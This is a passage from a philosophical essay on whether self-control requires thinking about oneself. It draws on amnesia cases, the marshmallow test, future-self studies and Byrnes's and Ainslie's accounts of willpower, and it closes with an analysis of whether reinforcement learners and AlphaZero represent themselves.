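The patients may have lost a general ability to construct scenes, not just scenes with themselves in them. McCormick and colleagues describe patients with hippocampal damage who could not imagine fictitious scenes, even ones unrelated to their own past or future. K.C. also had difficulty telling fairy tales in detail, though he could recognise the details when he heard them.

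The patients' choices therefore show that people can wait for a larger reward without imagining future scenes, but not that they can do so without a self-concept. These choices count against the all-forms thesis if it says that self-control requires episodic future thinking, but not if it says that self-control requires only the concept of "I". K.C. had that concept and may have thought "I'd rather have the $2,000". He may also have thought only "more money, and not too long to wait", and his choices would have looked the same.

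The money choices may also have required little self-control. They were hypothetical, so the patients had no cash in front of them and gave up nothing by choosing the later sum. Patt and colleagues point out that people can answer such questions from general knowledge of what money and delays are worth. K.C. had 30 years before his accident to acquire this knowledge. Someone who raids her savings every month could still give prudent answers on such a test.

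The photograph task had real delays, but participants had nothing left to resist once they had confirmed their choice. So neither task tests the second part of the hypothesis, that picturing oneself in the future maintains the motivation to wait. An exchange like Ellie's would be a better test. The patient would have a small piece of chocolate within reach and a larger one in view, so that he didn't have to remember what he was waiting for.

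## Children, adults and the thought of a future self

K.C. answered questions about money with no reward in front of him to resist, but the psychologist Walter Mischel gave young children a test in which they had to keep resisting one. A child at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School sat alone in a room with a marshmallow, a pretzel and a bell. She could eat the treat she preferred if she waited for the experimenter to come back. She could also ring the bell to bring him back at once, but then she got the other treat. Because she could end the wait whenever she liked, this is delay maintenance, as in Ellie's wait for the larger piece of chicken.

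Children of this age can say "I" and know their own names. The marshmallow test therefore can't show that a creature without a self-concept is able to wait, but it can show what affects how long children wait, and whether thinking about themselves is one of those factors.

### What let the children wait

Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in delay of gratification*, tested 32 children and found that they waited longest when they could see neither the treat they were waiting for nor the one they could have at once. Seeing either one shortened the wait by about the same amount. Mischel had at first expected that looking at the later reward would help, because a child could keep going by imagining how good it would taste. Mothers of preschool children make the same wrong prediction, according to the blog The Last Psychiatrist (2009).

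Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972), in *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, then varied what children did and thought about while they waited. The experimenter came back after 15 minutes unless the child rang the bell first. The table gives the average waits in minutes.

| Instruction or activity | Treats in view | Treats hidden under a cake tin |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.5 | 12.9 |
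| A toy spring to play with | 8.6 | – |
| "Think of something fun" | 12.1 and 13.3 (two experiments) | 14.5 |
| "Think of something sad" | about 4 to 5 | – |
| "Think about the treats" | about 4 to 5 | 0.8 |

The groups had only four to ten children each, and, oddly, children gave up sooner when they thought about hidden treats than about visible ones. Still, the main differences are very large. None of the eight children who thought about the hidden treats lasted more than two minutes, while five of the eight in the other two hidden-treat groups waited the full 15 minutes.

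Two other groups had the toy or the fun thoughts but no treat to wait for, and none of those 20 children stayed for 15 minutes. Half of the distracted children who were waiting for a treat stayed that long. So the later reward was part of the reason they stayed, as Beran's definition of self-control requires, and they weren't just enjoying themselves and forgetting about the bell.

Mischel and colleagues attribute the results to frustration. Wanting something one can't have yet is unpleasant, and attending to it makes the feeling worse. Covering the treats or thinking about something pleasant reduces the frustration.

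A child can also wait while thinking about the treat, provided she thinks about it differently. Mischel told The Psychologist that children who think of the marshmallow as delicious and chewy invariably eat it within a minute. In 1975 he and Nancy Baker had some children think of marshmallows as clouds and pretzels as logs. These children waited more than twice as long as those who thought about how the treats would taste. They waited about as long as children who thought fun thoughts, so there is little reason to prefer one method to the other, although The Last Psychiatrist claims that thinking of the treats as clouds or logs works even better than complete distraction.

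All these methods change how much the child attends to the food and its taste, and none of them adds a thought about herself. "Marshmallow, like a cloud" is X without S(X), and a cake tin hides a marshmallow whether or not the child is thinking about herself. All the children had a concept of themselves, so this doesn't prove that they could have waited without one. But that concept can't explain why some lasted twelve minutes, because the children who rang the bell within half a minute had it too.

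The strategies the children came up with themselves are harder to interpret. Some reached for the bell and then seemed to stop themselves by singing, hiding their heads in their arms or stamping their feet. These children may have noticed their own urge to ring, which would be a thought about themselves. Others recited the rule aloud, in the form "If I stop now I get this, but if I wait I get that". This version contains the word "I", but nobody else in the room could ring the bell or eat the marshmallow, so "bell, pretzel; no bell, marshmallow" would have guided the child just as well. One girl put her head down and fell asleep. She may have thought about her future self beforehand, but no such thought was keeping her from the bell while she slept.

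Imagining the reward shortened the children's waits, whereas in the studies of imagined futures, cues to future events tended to make adults choose later rewards. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. The adults chose between sums of money, usually while thinking about something other than the money, and the cash wasn't in front of them. The children had already chosen and were thinking about the food they were trying not to take. Picturing the future could therefore help people choose a later reward (delay choice) and still make it harder to keep waiting for it (delay maintenance).

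Early follow-ups suggested that children who waited longer did better later in life. But UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that when a team including Mischel followed the Bing children into their forties, waiting time did not predict any of about a dozen outcomes, such as net worth and smoking.

### A self that lasts through time

Perhaps the thought of oneself matters earlier, when a child decides whether a later reward is worth having. In 1997 the psychologists Thompson, Barresi and Moore offered children aged three to five choices between a sticker now and a better outcome later. The later outcome benefited the child in some choices and a playmate in others. Three-year-olds mostly favoured the immediate sticker. From about four, children became more willing to wait, whether the benefit was for themselves or for the playmate.

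The researchers suggested that at around four, children become able to imagine a desire that conflicts with their current one. If that is right, the new ability is not specifically about oneself, because a child uses it in the same way to consider another child's wish for a sticker and what she herself will want tomorrow.

Around the same age, children begin to pass a delayed version of the mark test. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues secretly put a large sticker on a child's head during a game and showed the child a recording of the game a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up for the sticker. Few three-year-olds did, although many could name the child on the screen. One girl gave her own name and then asked why the child in the video was wearing her shirt. Povinelli interpreted these failures to mean that three-year-olds do not yet connect their past and present selves.

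Lemmon and Moore reported in 2001 that preschool children who recognise themselves in a delayed recording also tend to choose later rewards. This correlation is informative only if it holds among children of the same age with similar language skills, because children get better at nearly everything between three and five, and a child who follows instructions well has an advantage on both tests.

Even a correlation that survives these controls supports only the claim that the two abilities develop together. The claim that waiting requires representing oneself as extended in time is stronger, because it predicts that no child will choose the later reward if she fails to recognise herself in the recording used in the delayed mark test.

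| | Passes, chooses later | Passes, chooses sooner | Fails, chooses later | Fails, chooses sooner | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Researcher B | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |

The correlation is the same in both invented samples, but only the second fits the claim that self-control requires a representation of oneself, so the correlation alone can't settle the question. In the first sample, five children chose the later reward without passing the self-recognition test. A defender of the claim could say that some of those five made a mistake on the test, so researchers would have to test them again.

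It is also unclear whether the delayed mark test measures a sense of oneself in time. Thomas Suddendorf found that three-year-olds had trouble using a delayed video to find a hidden object, a task that doesn't involve their own appearance. Young children may not understand how a recording relates to the present, whether or not they are in it.

### Working as Batman

If thinking about oneself helps with self-control, children should show more self-control when an adult reminds them to think about themselves. In "The Batman Effect" (2017), Rachel White and colleagues asked 180 children aged four and six to do a repetitive computer task for ten minutes. The children could take a break at any time to play a very attractive video game.

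One group of children reflected on their work in the first person, asking "Am I working hard?" A second group used their own names, so a girl called Anna would ask "Is Anna working hard?" A third group pretended to be a hard-working character such as Batman and asked whether Batman was working hard. The children who pretended to be someone else worked longest, followed by those who used their own names and then those who used "I".

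The result fits poorly with the view that people get self-control by picturing themselves doing the better thing. But the children in the Batman group still represented themselves, under the name Batman. To answer whether Batman is working hard, a child has to look at her own work, and she has to know that she is Batman in this game. Unlike Perry in the supermarket, these children knew that they were thinking about themselves.

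White and colleagues call the technique self-distancing, or looking at one's own situation as an outsider would. Distance may make the video game less tempting in the same way that thinking of a cloud makes a marshmallow less tempting. But Batman also gives the child an admired example to live up to, which the child's own name doesn't. That comes close to an evaluative self-image, except that the child has borrowed it. Pretending to be Batman is also more fun than asking oneself questions, and the fun might make a dull task easier to bear.

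The study supports the claim that some ways of thinking about oneself help more than others, but it can't show that self-control requires any of them. It measured persistence at a dull task, which may not draw on the same abilities as waiting for a larger reward.

### The face in forty years

Adults know that they will exist in forty years, but they differ in how attached they feel to the person they will be then. In 2009 Hal Hershfield and colleagues asked people to show how close they felt to their future selves by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. People who chose more overlap were more patient about money and had more savings. O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti (2015), in *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, describe a similar result from Bartels and Rips. Participants felt closer to their near-future selves than to more distant ones,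 and the closer they felt, the more they preferred delayed rewards.

Not every study has found that people who feel closer to their future selves discount future rewards less steeply. In 2003 Shane Frederick asked people how similar they expected to be to their future selves, and their answers did not predict how steeply they discounted. It is also unclear which causes which, since someone with a good pension may find it more pleasant to feel close to her older self.

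Hershfield's experiments with aged portraits avoid that problem. In a 2011 study, people entered a virtual room and saw in a mirror either their present face or a computer-aged version of it. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others.

Hershfield's team also compared people who saw their own aged face with people who saw someone else's, because seeing any old face might make people think about retirement. Only seeing their own face made people favour later rewards. This experiment comes closer than the others to comparing S(X) with X, because both groups had old age in mind but only one had their own in mind. It is probably the best evidence for the aid thesis.

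The experiments measured choices people made shortly after seeing the face, and the $1,000 was imaginary. In 2023, Hershfield and others published a field trial with customers of a Mexican bank that used real retirement accounts. Customers who had the chance to see an aged picture of themselves were somewhat more likely to contribute. This is encouraging, but the picture may have worked partly because it was an unusually striking reminder to save.

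O'Connell and colleagues propose that a familiar future self makes people more patient because we judge a later reward by simulating how its recipient will feel, much as we put ourselves in another person's place. In one of their studies, 63 people made choices for themselves and for others, and they chose delayed rewards less often for socially distant people than for close ones. O'Connell and colleagues also cite a study by Jones and Rachlin, in which people who gave up money so that distant acquaintances could have more also tended to be patient about their own money.

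If the proposal is right, self-control depends on how close people feel to whoever will get the reward, even if that is someone else. The woman with the savings account might save just as patiently for her daughter's car as for her own, and she wouldn't have to think of herself as the car's owner to do so. An aged portrait of herself would then help because it makes her future self less of a stranger, and a photograph of her daughter at the wheel might help in the same way.

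The theory is hard to test, however, because it includes two effects of distance that work against each other. As the future self becomes more remote, we share its feelings less, which should make us impatient. But we also find it easier to set aside our present point of view, including our dislike of waiting, which should make us patient. Unless someone measures the two effects separately, the theory can fit almost any result.

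O'Connell and colleagues also suggest why people with amnesia discount money normally. Simulating how a reward will feel may not require imagining the occasion in detail, so the patients could have done it even though they couldn't describe a single future scene. This is plausible, but the patients' choices about money can't confirm it, because general knowledge could also explain those choices.

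It is also unclear whether feeling close to one's future self improves self-control. A man who sees his retired self as a stranger may care little about that stranger's comfort. If he then spends his money, he is acting on what he cares about, not giving in to an impulse. An aged portrait of himself could change how much he values the later reward without making him any better at resisting impulses to spend.

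### Learning to invest by following instructions

All the adults in these studies already had the idea of a future self. Gary Comstock, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, offers an account of how people learn to make sacrifices for the future before they have that idea. He is interested in what American courts should award when someone wrongfully kills a pet. He thinks the animal may itself have lost the benefits of its efforts to improve its skills.

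In *Nonhuman Self-Investment Value*, Comstock (2019) argued that dogs think about their futures. A later draft, *Companion animal cooperative self-investment* (2022), makes a more modest claim. Comstock's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists an article with a similar title as still under review at the journal *Animal Sentience*.

1. To invest in oneself explicitly is to give up something one wants now, intentionally, in order to secure a larger reward in the future.
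2. No animal, human or otherwise, is born able to do this. Everyone who can do it learned it from someone else.
3. The learner begins by following a teacher's instructions without deliberating about them. Comstock calls this implicit cooperative self-investment.
4. To follow instructions in this way, the learner must anticipate the near future and put off a short-term desire. It does not have to think about itself, let alone its future self.
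5. So people learn to hold back before they can think about their future selves, and acquire that thought in the course of the training.

A toddler who tries to brush his teeth the way his father does is investing in this implicit sense. He will benefit from the skill later, but he isn't planning for that. Comstock thinks a dog learning to stay in the yard when it sees a rabbit is doing much the same.

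The claim that everyone learned this from someone else is the weakest step, because the draft gives no evidence for it. The children at Bing invented songs and hiding games without a teacher in the room, though their parents may have taught them something similar at home. But Mischel's experiments do illustrate how much an instruction can achieve. When an adult suggested thinking of something fun, children who would otherwise have rung the bell within half a minute waited twelve minutes, and they didn't need to know why it worked.

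Comstock's example of a toddler supports him less than he supposes. Three-year-old Kylee is playing with her doll when her mother asks whether she needs the potty. Her impulse is to say no and go on playing. To answer properly, she must attend to her body and ask herself whether she really has to go. That is a thought about herself, even if it isn't about her future self. A child who brushes her teeth when told to would be a better example, because "brush now" is enough to guide her.

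The draft also lists episodic memory among the four abilities that implicit self-investment requires, but then describes episodic memory as requiring self-consciousness and the ability to think about one's future self. These claims can't both be right if implicit self-investment requires no thought of oneself. Comstock could make the argument consistent by dropping the requirement for full episodic memory. His own evidence suggests this, since the dogs he discusses showed only "episodic-like" memory when they imitated an action they had seen up to an hour before. K.C.'s choices suggest that Comstock would lose little by this change.

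Like the dogs trained to stay, the learner may only be obeying. Comstock replies that learners eventually adopt the teacher's goal as their own, and sometimes set themselves a harder one. He mentions a border collie that tries to separate more sheep than the trainer asked for. This is the right kind of evidence, but he offers it as an illustration and cites no experiment. A better test would be to remove the teacher and see whether the learner still holds back for the sake of the later result.

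If Comstock is right about how the training starts, some restraint comes before any thought of a future self, which counts against the all-forms thesis at that grade. The some-forms thesis survives, because he says explicit investment requires self-consciousness and planning for one's own future. But his definition of explicit investment mentions only an intentional sacrifice and a larger reward later. The woman who gives up restaurant meals with the thought "car, by next summer" satisfies that definition, and he doesn't explain why she would also have to think of herself.

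## An adult getting out of bed: what a thought about oneself may add

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI, suggests that a plan can allow for one's own weaknesses if it includes thoughts about oneself. This is one reason the woman saving for a car might have to think of herself. Byrnes's example in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024) is a person lying in bed with a train to catch and a very soft pillow.

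Byrnes starts from the idea that every thought has a valence, a positive or negative value that makes it motivating or off-putting. The brain keeps positive thoughts and drops negative ones. When the thought of an outcome is positive, the brain automatically starts planning towards it. Someone might like the idea of driving to the beach, then think of sitting in traffic and stay at home.

One reader objected that many people worry a lot, although worries are unpleasant. Byrnes answered that anxiety holds our attention involuntarily, as an itch does. That is plausible, but it means that whether a thought stays in mind depends on more than how pleasant or unpleasant it is.

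Byrnes introduced the notation S(X) for the thought of oneself doing X. For the adult in bed, the attractive thought about the train is an S(X), "myself getting up and catching it", while the attractive thought about the pillow is just an X, its softness.

Either thought can lead the commuter to plan. The thought of getting up leads him to promise himself a mocha if he reaches the station early enough to queue for coffee. The thought of the pillow leads him to look for reasons why five more minutes would be fine. Byrnes thinks the two motives work in much the same way, although the commuter would say that he *wants* to get up and that the pillow is stopping him.

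### Planning around one's own mind

According to Byrnes, the difference is how elaborate the plans can become. Suppose a man trying to quit smoking is attracted to the thought of a cigarette but not to the thought of himself smoking. He could plan to visit his friend Jo, where the smell of smoke would help him overcome his resolution. But this plan makes him think of himself smoking, which is unpleasant, so he drops it. The commuter doesn't have this problem, because he likes the thought of himself getting up. So people can make long plans to steer their own attention in service of a goal only if the goal's S(X) is attractive.

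Byrnes gives a counterexample in an earlier part of the series, *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* (2024). The smoker knows there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back, without thinking of himself as smoking. Byrnes treats such cases as a minor exception, because the plans are quick and simple and mostly involve moving things.

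The exception matters more for the question of self-representation than for Byrnes, because it suggests that a person can plan several steps ahead without S(X). If S(X) adds anything, it is the ability to make plans that treat one's own mind as an obstacle or a tool.

Even this narrower claim is hard to test. A man who has sworn off alcohol might hide bottles around the house in case he manages to stick to his resolution. He would be planning skilfully around his own mind to give in. Byrnes could reply that the man must have liked the thought of himself drinking when he hid the bottles, just as he says someone who makes elaborate excuses for staying in bed must want to stay there at that moment. But if skilful planning is the evidence that S(X) was attractive, nothing could count against the claim. To test it, we would need a separate measure of how attractive S(X) was before the planning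 began.

Byrnes himself explains why introspection can't provide that measure. Examining one's own wanting brings S(X) to mind, and if S(X) is unpleasant, the wanting tends to stop. So people can only observe themselves wanting things they are comfortable wanting. He compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone looks. The same illusion could make thoughts about oneself seem to be involved in self-control more often than they are.

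The commuter probably needs S(X) to think of the deal, since he has to know that a mocha would tempt him. But he needs only "mocha, if early" to carry it out, and a friend could have suggested the deal. Keeping food out of sight, which helped both dogs and children to wait, doesn't require a thought about oneself either.

### Willpower as held attention

The commuter could also get up by what he would call sheer force of will. For Byrnes, this means deliberately keeping S(getting up) at the centre of his attention, so that the feeling of the pillow can't enter it. Because the thought is attractive, he then gets up.

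This doesn't always work. Byrnes hypothesizes that this is because people innately dislike controlling their attention deliberately, and dislike it more the harder they have to concentrate. If the commuter concentrates too weakly, the pillow distracts him from the thought. If he has to concentrate too hard, the effort makes the whole plan unattractive and he drops it.

Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let v be the attraction of the thought of getting up, p the strength of attention needed to keep the pillow out, and c the unpleasantness of each unit of attention. Willpower succeeds only if

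v > cp

If v is 6, p is 2 and c is 2, the effort comes to 4, which is less than v, so he gets up. If a bad night raises c to 4, the effort comes to 8, which is more than v, so he stays in bed. He could make getting up more likely by promising himself the mocha, which raises v, or by swapping the soft pillow for a lumpy one, which lowers p.

This formula doesn't require the thought to be about him. If he could hold "8.10 train" in mind as firmly, it would keep the pillow out of mind just as well. Byrnes himself says that people absorbed in a task, in a flow state, have no self-reflective thoughts, yet their attention stays on the task. The comparison is imperfect because someone in a flow state isn't usually fighting a temptation. Still, his account better explains which goals people are willing to support with willpower than why willpower would need a thought about oneself.

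An attractive S(X) may also not be enough to make a person do X. In another of Byrnes's examples, a person fully intends to step into an ice-cold shower and then can't do it, because the cold water is unappealing even though the thought of stepping in was attractive.

Byrnes suggests that controlling one's attention is unpleasant because stray thoughts are sometimes useful, so blocking them has a disadvantage that would have influenced evolution. Like Robert Kurzban, who criticised the sugar explanation of ego depletion, he doesn't think the disadvantage is energy use. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a runner may produce 200 watts of mechanical power and 600 watts of heat.

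Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has tested whether the brain has a signal that makes strong attention unpleasant. One reader asked why willpower would run out and then come back. The hypothesis can explain why people avoid using willpower, but it doesn't predict that they recover after a rest. Byrnes says the cost, c, varies with mood and situation, so it could rise during a long day and fall overnight, but this only restates what the reader wanted explained.

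### Pride in saving for a car

Willpower of this kind might get someone out of bed, but it probably couldn't get them through fifteen years of medical training. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes proposes that most long projects depend on a different motive. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor may sign up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience that being one is rewarding. Something must motivate her now, and Byrnes claims that the motive is almost always approval.

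He thinks the brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when other people, especially those we admire, think well of us. It also works when we merely imagine their approval, which is how he explains pride. He guesses that this happens thousands of times a day in most people. The circuit he proposes for it, in the hypothalamus, is hypothetical.

Byrnes also uses the example of saving for a car, although his saver needs only three months. He thinks saving is already pleasant for her overall, because she is proud of it and tells her friends about her progress, or at least imagines telling them. He therefore denies that she is doing something unpleasant now for a benefit later.

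If he is right, saving may not be self-control as defined here, because she would be giving up one immediate pleasure for a greater one. We could test this by asking whether she would keep saving if the car became unavailable but her friends still admired her thrift. If so, she is saving for the admiration, and if not, the car is at least part of her reason.

One reader objected that a concept that can explain saving for a car can be stretched to explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't. Another replied that social reward is a well-established motive, and that the question is how often it drives us. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because approval can be a real motive without sustaining most long projects. Byrnes also said that he was mostly describing the median person, not the majority of successful scientists or company founders.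 These people complete unusually long projects, so some other motive must be able to sustain such projects.

A bigger problem is that, on Byrnes's own theory of valence, every attractive thought motivates us immediately, so the thought of the car can motivate the saver too. She may enjoy thinking "car, by next summer" every time she pays money in, whether or not anyone would admire her for it. So the need for a motive in the present doesn't show that the motive is approval.

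People who care little about approval would be a useful test of whether long projects depend on pride. Byrnes thinks sociopaths lack most of this reward, yet he describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who now heads research at a major American university. This is weak evidence that long projects don't depend on pride, since it is one person with an informal diagnosis. Impulsive sociopaths wouldn't settle the matter either, because Byrnes attributes their impulsiveness to low physical arousal.

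Another reader said he replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose. He then began to feel proud of acting in his own interest, which he had almost never felt before. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the finding that children worked longer when they pretended to be Batman.

Pride of this kind requires the highest grade of self-representation, an evaluative self-image, because the saver has to picture herself as her friends would see her. Responding to approval from someone in the room may require much less. A dog praised for holding a stay might register only that its owner is pleased.

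### Readers who find no inner agent

According to Byrnes, most people feel that something inside them makes their decisions and exerts their willpower. He calls this the Active Self. He thinks people have this concept, but nothing in the brain corresponds to it. In his account, thoughts with positive valence lead to planning and action, and people then attribute the result to an agent.

Some readers didn't recognise the feeling. One was astonished that anyone thinks of themselves this way. Another described decisions as a process in which options come up, something ranks them, and the top one happens. This reader looked for an agent between the ranking and the action, and found none in most everyday situations, including those that took willpower. When the reader finished some software despite being tired, the thought that someone was depending on it became part of the ranking.

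Byrnes replied that anyone who has the idea of willpower must also have some idea of what exercises it. The second reader's description makes this doubtful. In January 2026 Byrnes changed his term for the inner agent from "homunculus" to "Active Self", and admitted that he had underestimated how much people's self-concepts vary.

These reports suggest that people can control themselves without feeling that an agent is in charge. They don't refute his account of how people act, since he also denies that there is an inner agent. Byrnes cites more striking cases from research on meditators, some of whom report no sense of agency but still write books or pursue tenure. They may still use S(X), since a person can think "I have a chapter to finish" without feeling that an inner agent is making the decision.

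### Treating this morning as a test case

George Ainslie, whose pigeons pecked a key to keep a temptation from appearing, gives a different account of resolve in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He argues that we resist temptation by treating today's choice as a test case. If the commuter stays in bed this morning, he has reason to expect that he will do the same tomorrow. He is therefore comparing a series of lie-ins with a series of trains, rather than one lie-in with one train.

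The hyperbolic formula shows why this can change his choice. Suppose k is 1 per hour, staying in bed is worth 52 now, and catching the train is worth 100 an hour later. He faces the same choice every 24 hours. The table gives the sums of the present values.

| Mornings he treats as one choice | Staying in bed | Getting up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 55.8 |

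He prefers to stay in bed if he considers only this morning, but to get up if he thinks this choice will settle three mornings. With exponential discounting, grouping the choices would not change his preference, because both rewards lose value by the same factor from one morning to the next.

Grouping the choices does not in itself require self-representation. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso reported that rats chose a larger, later reward more often when each choice determined three rewards in a row. But the experimenters did the grouping for the rats, whereas the commuter has to do it himself, by taking this morning's choice as evidence about the ones to come. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students became more patient when one choice determined several rewards, and also, to a lesser degree, when the researchers only suggested that their current choice might indicate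 what they would choose later.

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that getting up today may be evidence that one will get up tomorrow, but doesn't cause it. If the commuter's future choices don't depend on this one, it seems irrational to get up in order to influence them. Ainslie answers that they do depend on it, because a lapse weakens the commuter's confidence in his resolution and so gives him less reason to get up next time. This could be right for a new resolution, but it is less convincing for someone who has got up on time for years and knows that one lie-in will change nothing.

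Ainslie's method requires the commuter to represent himself as extended in time, because he has to see the choices of past and future mornings as choices by the same person. The thought "bed today, bed tomorrow", which doesn't mention him, might be enough for someone who lived alone and had never seen anyone else oversleep, just as the Z-landers didn't need to represent Z-land. But the commuter may have a brother who sleeps late every day. His brother's choices are weak evidence about his own, so he has to keep track of whose choices are whose.

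### Small acts, skill and the strongest desire

Chandra Sripada breaks self-control into much smaller parts in "The Atoms of Self-Control" (2021). On his view, a craving produces a stream of brief pulls rather than pushing us into action all at once. The commuter's attention drifts to the pillow, an excuse occurs to him, and his hand reaches for the blanket. Self-control, he argues, is a skilled series of small mental acts that stop these pulls one by one. Acts of the same kind let someone who sees the word "red" printed in green name the ink color instead of reading the word.

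For each act, the commuter needs a goal and a signal that a response conflicts with it. The signal is about something happening in him, but it does not have to represent him as the one it is happening to. A signal with the content "not the blanket" would be enough. The study that measured electrical activity in dogs' brains suggests that dogs may be capable of something similar.

In "The Skill of Self-Control" (2021), Juan Pablo Bermúdez asks how a vague intention like "get up on time" leads to the right action at the right moment. (He is not the José Luis Bermúdez who wrote *Understanding 'I'*.) He answers that self-control is a skill of choosing strategies, checking how well they are working, and changing them when necessary. The feeling of effort is part of the feedback, so if concentrating on the train becomes too hard, a skilled person might try sitting up instead.

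This requires information about one's own mental state, but again not always a thought about oneself. "Too hard, try something else" can guide the commuter because the effort he feels is always his own. The skill becomes self-reflective when he chooses a strategy ahead of time. He has to predict his own behavior if he puts the alarm clock across the room because he expects to switch it off half asleep. But he could instead have picked up the habit from a parent, or discovered by accident that it works.

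Julia Haas, in "Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?" (2021), denies that anyone can resist their strongest desire at the moment of acting. She draws on models in which several brain systems assign values to our options and the competition between them determines what we do. If the commuter gets up, then on her view getting up was his strongest desire at that moment. Haas accepts that people can control very strong desires, as long as these aren't the strongest.

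Sripada disagrees, arguing that the mind is divided, so that a deliberative part can block whichever desire is strongest at the time. The dispute depends partly on how we measure strength. If the strongest desire is by definition the one that wins, Haas's claim is true but we learn nothing about the commuter from it. The claim becomes interesting if we measure strength some other way, for example by how intense the craving feels, but then people seem to act against their strongest desire quite often.

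On Byrnes's account of willpower, the commuter gets up only if the plan is attractive overall, even with the effort included. This fits Haas's view better than Sripada's. If Byrnes is right, a thought about himself can't overrule the commuter's desires, but it can help by making getting up more attractive or by keeping his mind off the pillow. Other things can do both as well.

### Which techniques need a self-model

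| Technique | What one must represent about oneself |
|---|---|
| Looking away, or thinking of coffee | nothing |
| Holding a goal in mind | nothing, unless the goal is an S(X), as Byrnes supposes |
| Stopping each pull as it comes | at most the pull itself |
| Changing strategy when one gets too hard | one's current effort |
| Moving the alarm clock out of habit | nothing |
| Moving it because one expects to give in | one's own later choice |
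| Inventing a deal with oneself | what would tempt or persuade one |
| Treating today as a test case | one's past and future choices as a series |
| Taking pride in the effort | how one looks to others |

The last four techniques need a self-model, and the others can work without one. This supports the some-forms thesis only in a limited sense. Pride in one's own effort obviously requires a thought about oneself, but it doesn't follow that saving money or getting up does. A stronger version of the thesis would need a result that people can achieve only with one of those four techniques. The best candidate is resisting a new temptation alone and without a habit or advice to rely on, because the person has to work out in advance how they are likely to give in.

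## Programs that plan: reinforcement learners and game players

Researchers can look inside a small computer program, but they have to infer what a dog or a pigeon represents from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program begins by acting more or less at random, receives points from its environment, and gradually changes its choices to collect more. Such programs often pass up a small reward for a larger, later one.

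### How a program learns to wait

Most reinforcement learners compare courses of action by their discounted return. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The program discounts rewards exponentially, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so its preference between two rewards doesn't reverse as they get closer.

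Suppose a program at the start of a corridor can take 1 point now, which ends the run, or walk on and get 10 points after 5 steps. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the 10 points are worth 5.9 now, so the program should walk on. If γ is 0.5, they are worth 0.31, so it should take the 1 point. The two choices are worth the same when 10γ⁵ = 1, which is at a γ of about 0.63.

Even a program with a high γ takes the single point at first, because it has not yet found the 10. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates the return for each action at each square. After every move, it updates its estimate for that move to the reward received plus γ times the best estimate at the next square. (In practice, it usually moves the estimate only part of the way.) It also moves at random now and then, and one of these moves eventually starts it down the corridor. With γ at 0.9, learning goes as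 follows.

1. On the first complete walk, the last action earns 10 points, so its estimate becomes 10. The estimates for the earlier actions stay at 0.
2. On the second walk, the action before it leads to a square where the best estimate is 10, so its own estimate becomes 9.
3. The value spreads back by one action per walk, through 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. After the sixth walk, the estimate for setting off is 5.9, and from then on the program prefers to walk.

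The program stores very little:

- an estimate for each action at each square
- the number of the square it is on
- γ, and how often to make a random move

None of this has to represent the program. The square number gives the program's location, but it works like "here", since the program never handles anyone else's position. γ makes the program patient without representing it as patient. Some programs receive a map of the whole maze with their own position marked. That marker is arguably a modest self-representation, but the corridor program waits without one.

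### Searching through future moves

A program that plans ahead seems more likely to need a representation of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (David Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has tried less often, to which the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good positions. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

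AlphaZero is given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which learns a model instead. Given a possible move, the model predicts the immediate reward, the eventual return, and which move the program's own search would choose next.

Both programs represent moves they may later make, so one could say that they represent themselves making those moves. A rook sacrifice is good only if the program follows it up correctly, so its value depends on what the program itself will do. MuZero is even trained to predict the moves its search will later select, so these predictions are right or wrong about this particular program.

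But AlphaZero receives the board from the point of view of whichever side is to move, and the same network chooses for both sides. To consider the opponent's reply, it turns the board round and repeats the calculation. It therefore predicts the replies it would make itself, even if the opponent is a beginner. It only has to track whose turn it is, and whenever it has to act, the turn is its own. So "to move" works for AlphaZero as "here" does for Perry's Z-landers.

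The second answer seems better. Suppose a much weaker program were going to take over AlphaZero's side in three moves. A planner that represented itself as the one making the later moves would have to change its plan and avoid sacrifices that need an accurate follow-up. AlphaZero would search exactly as before, because it represents X ("rook takes pawn, then queen to h5") and has no separate way to represent who plays the queen move. MuZero comes closer to S(X), but its search would not change either.

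### Predicting one's own choice

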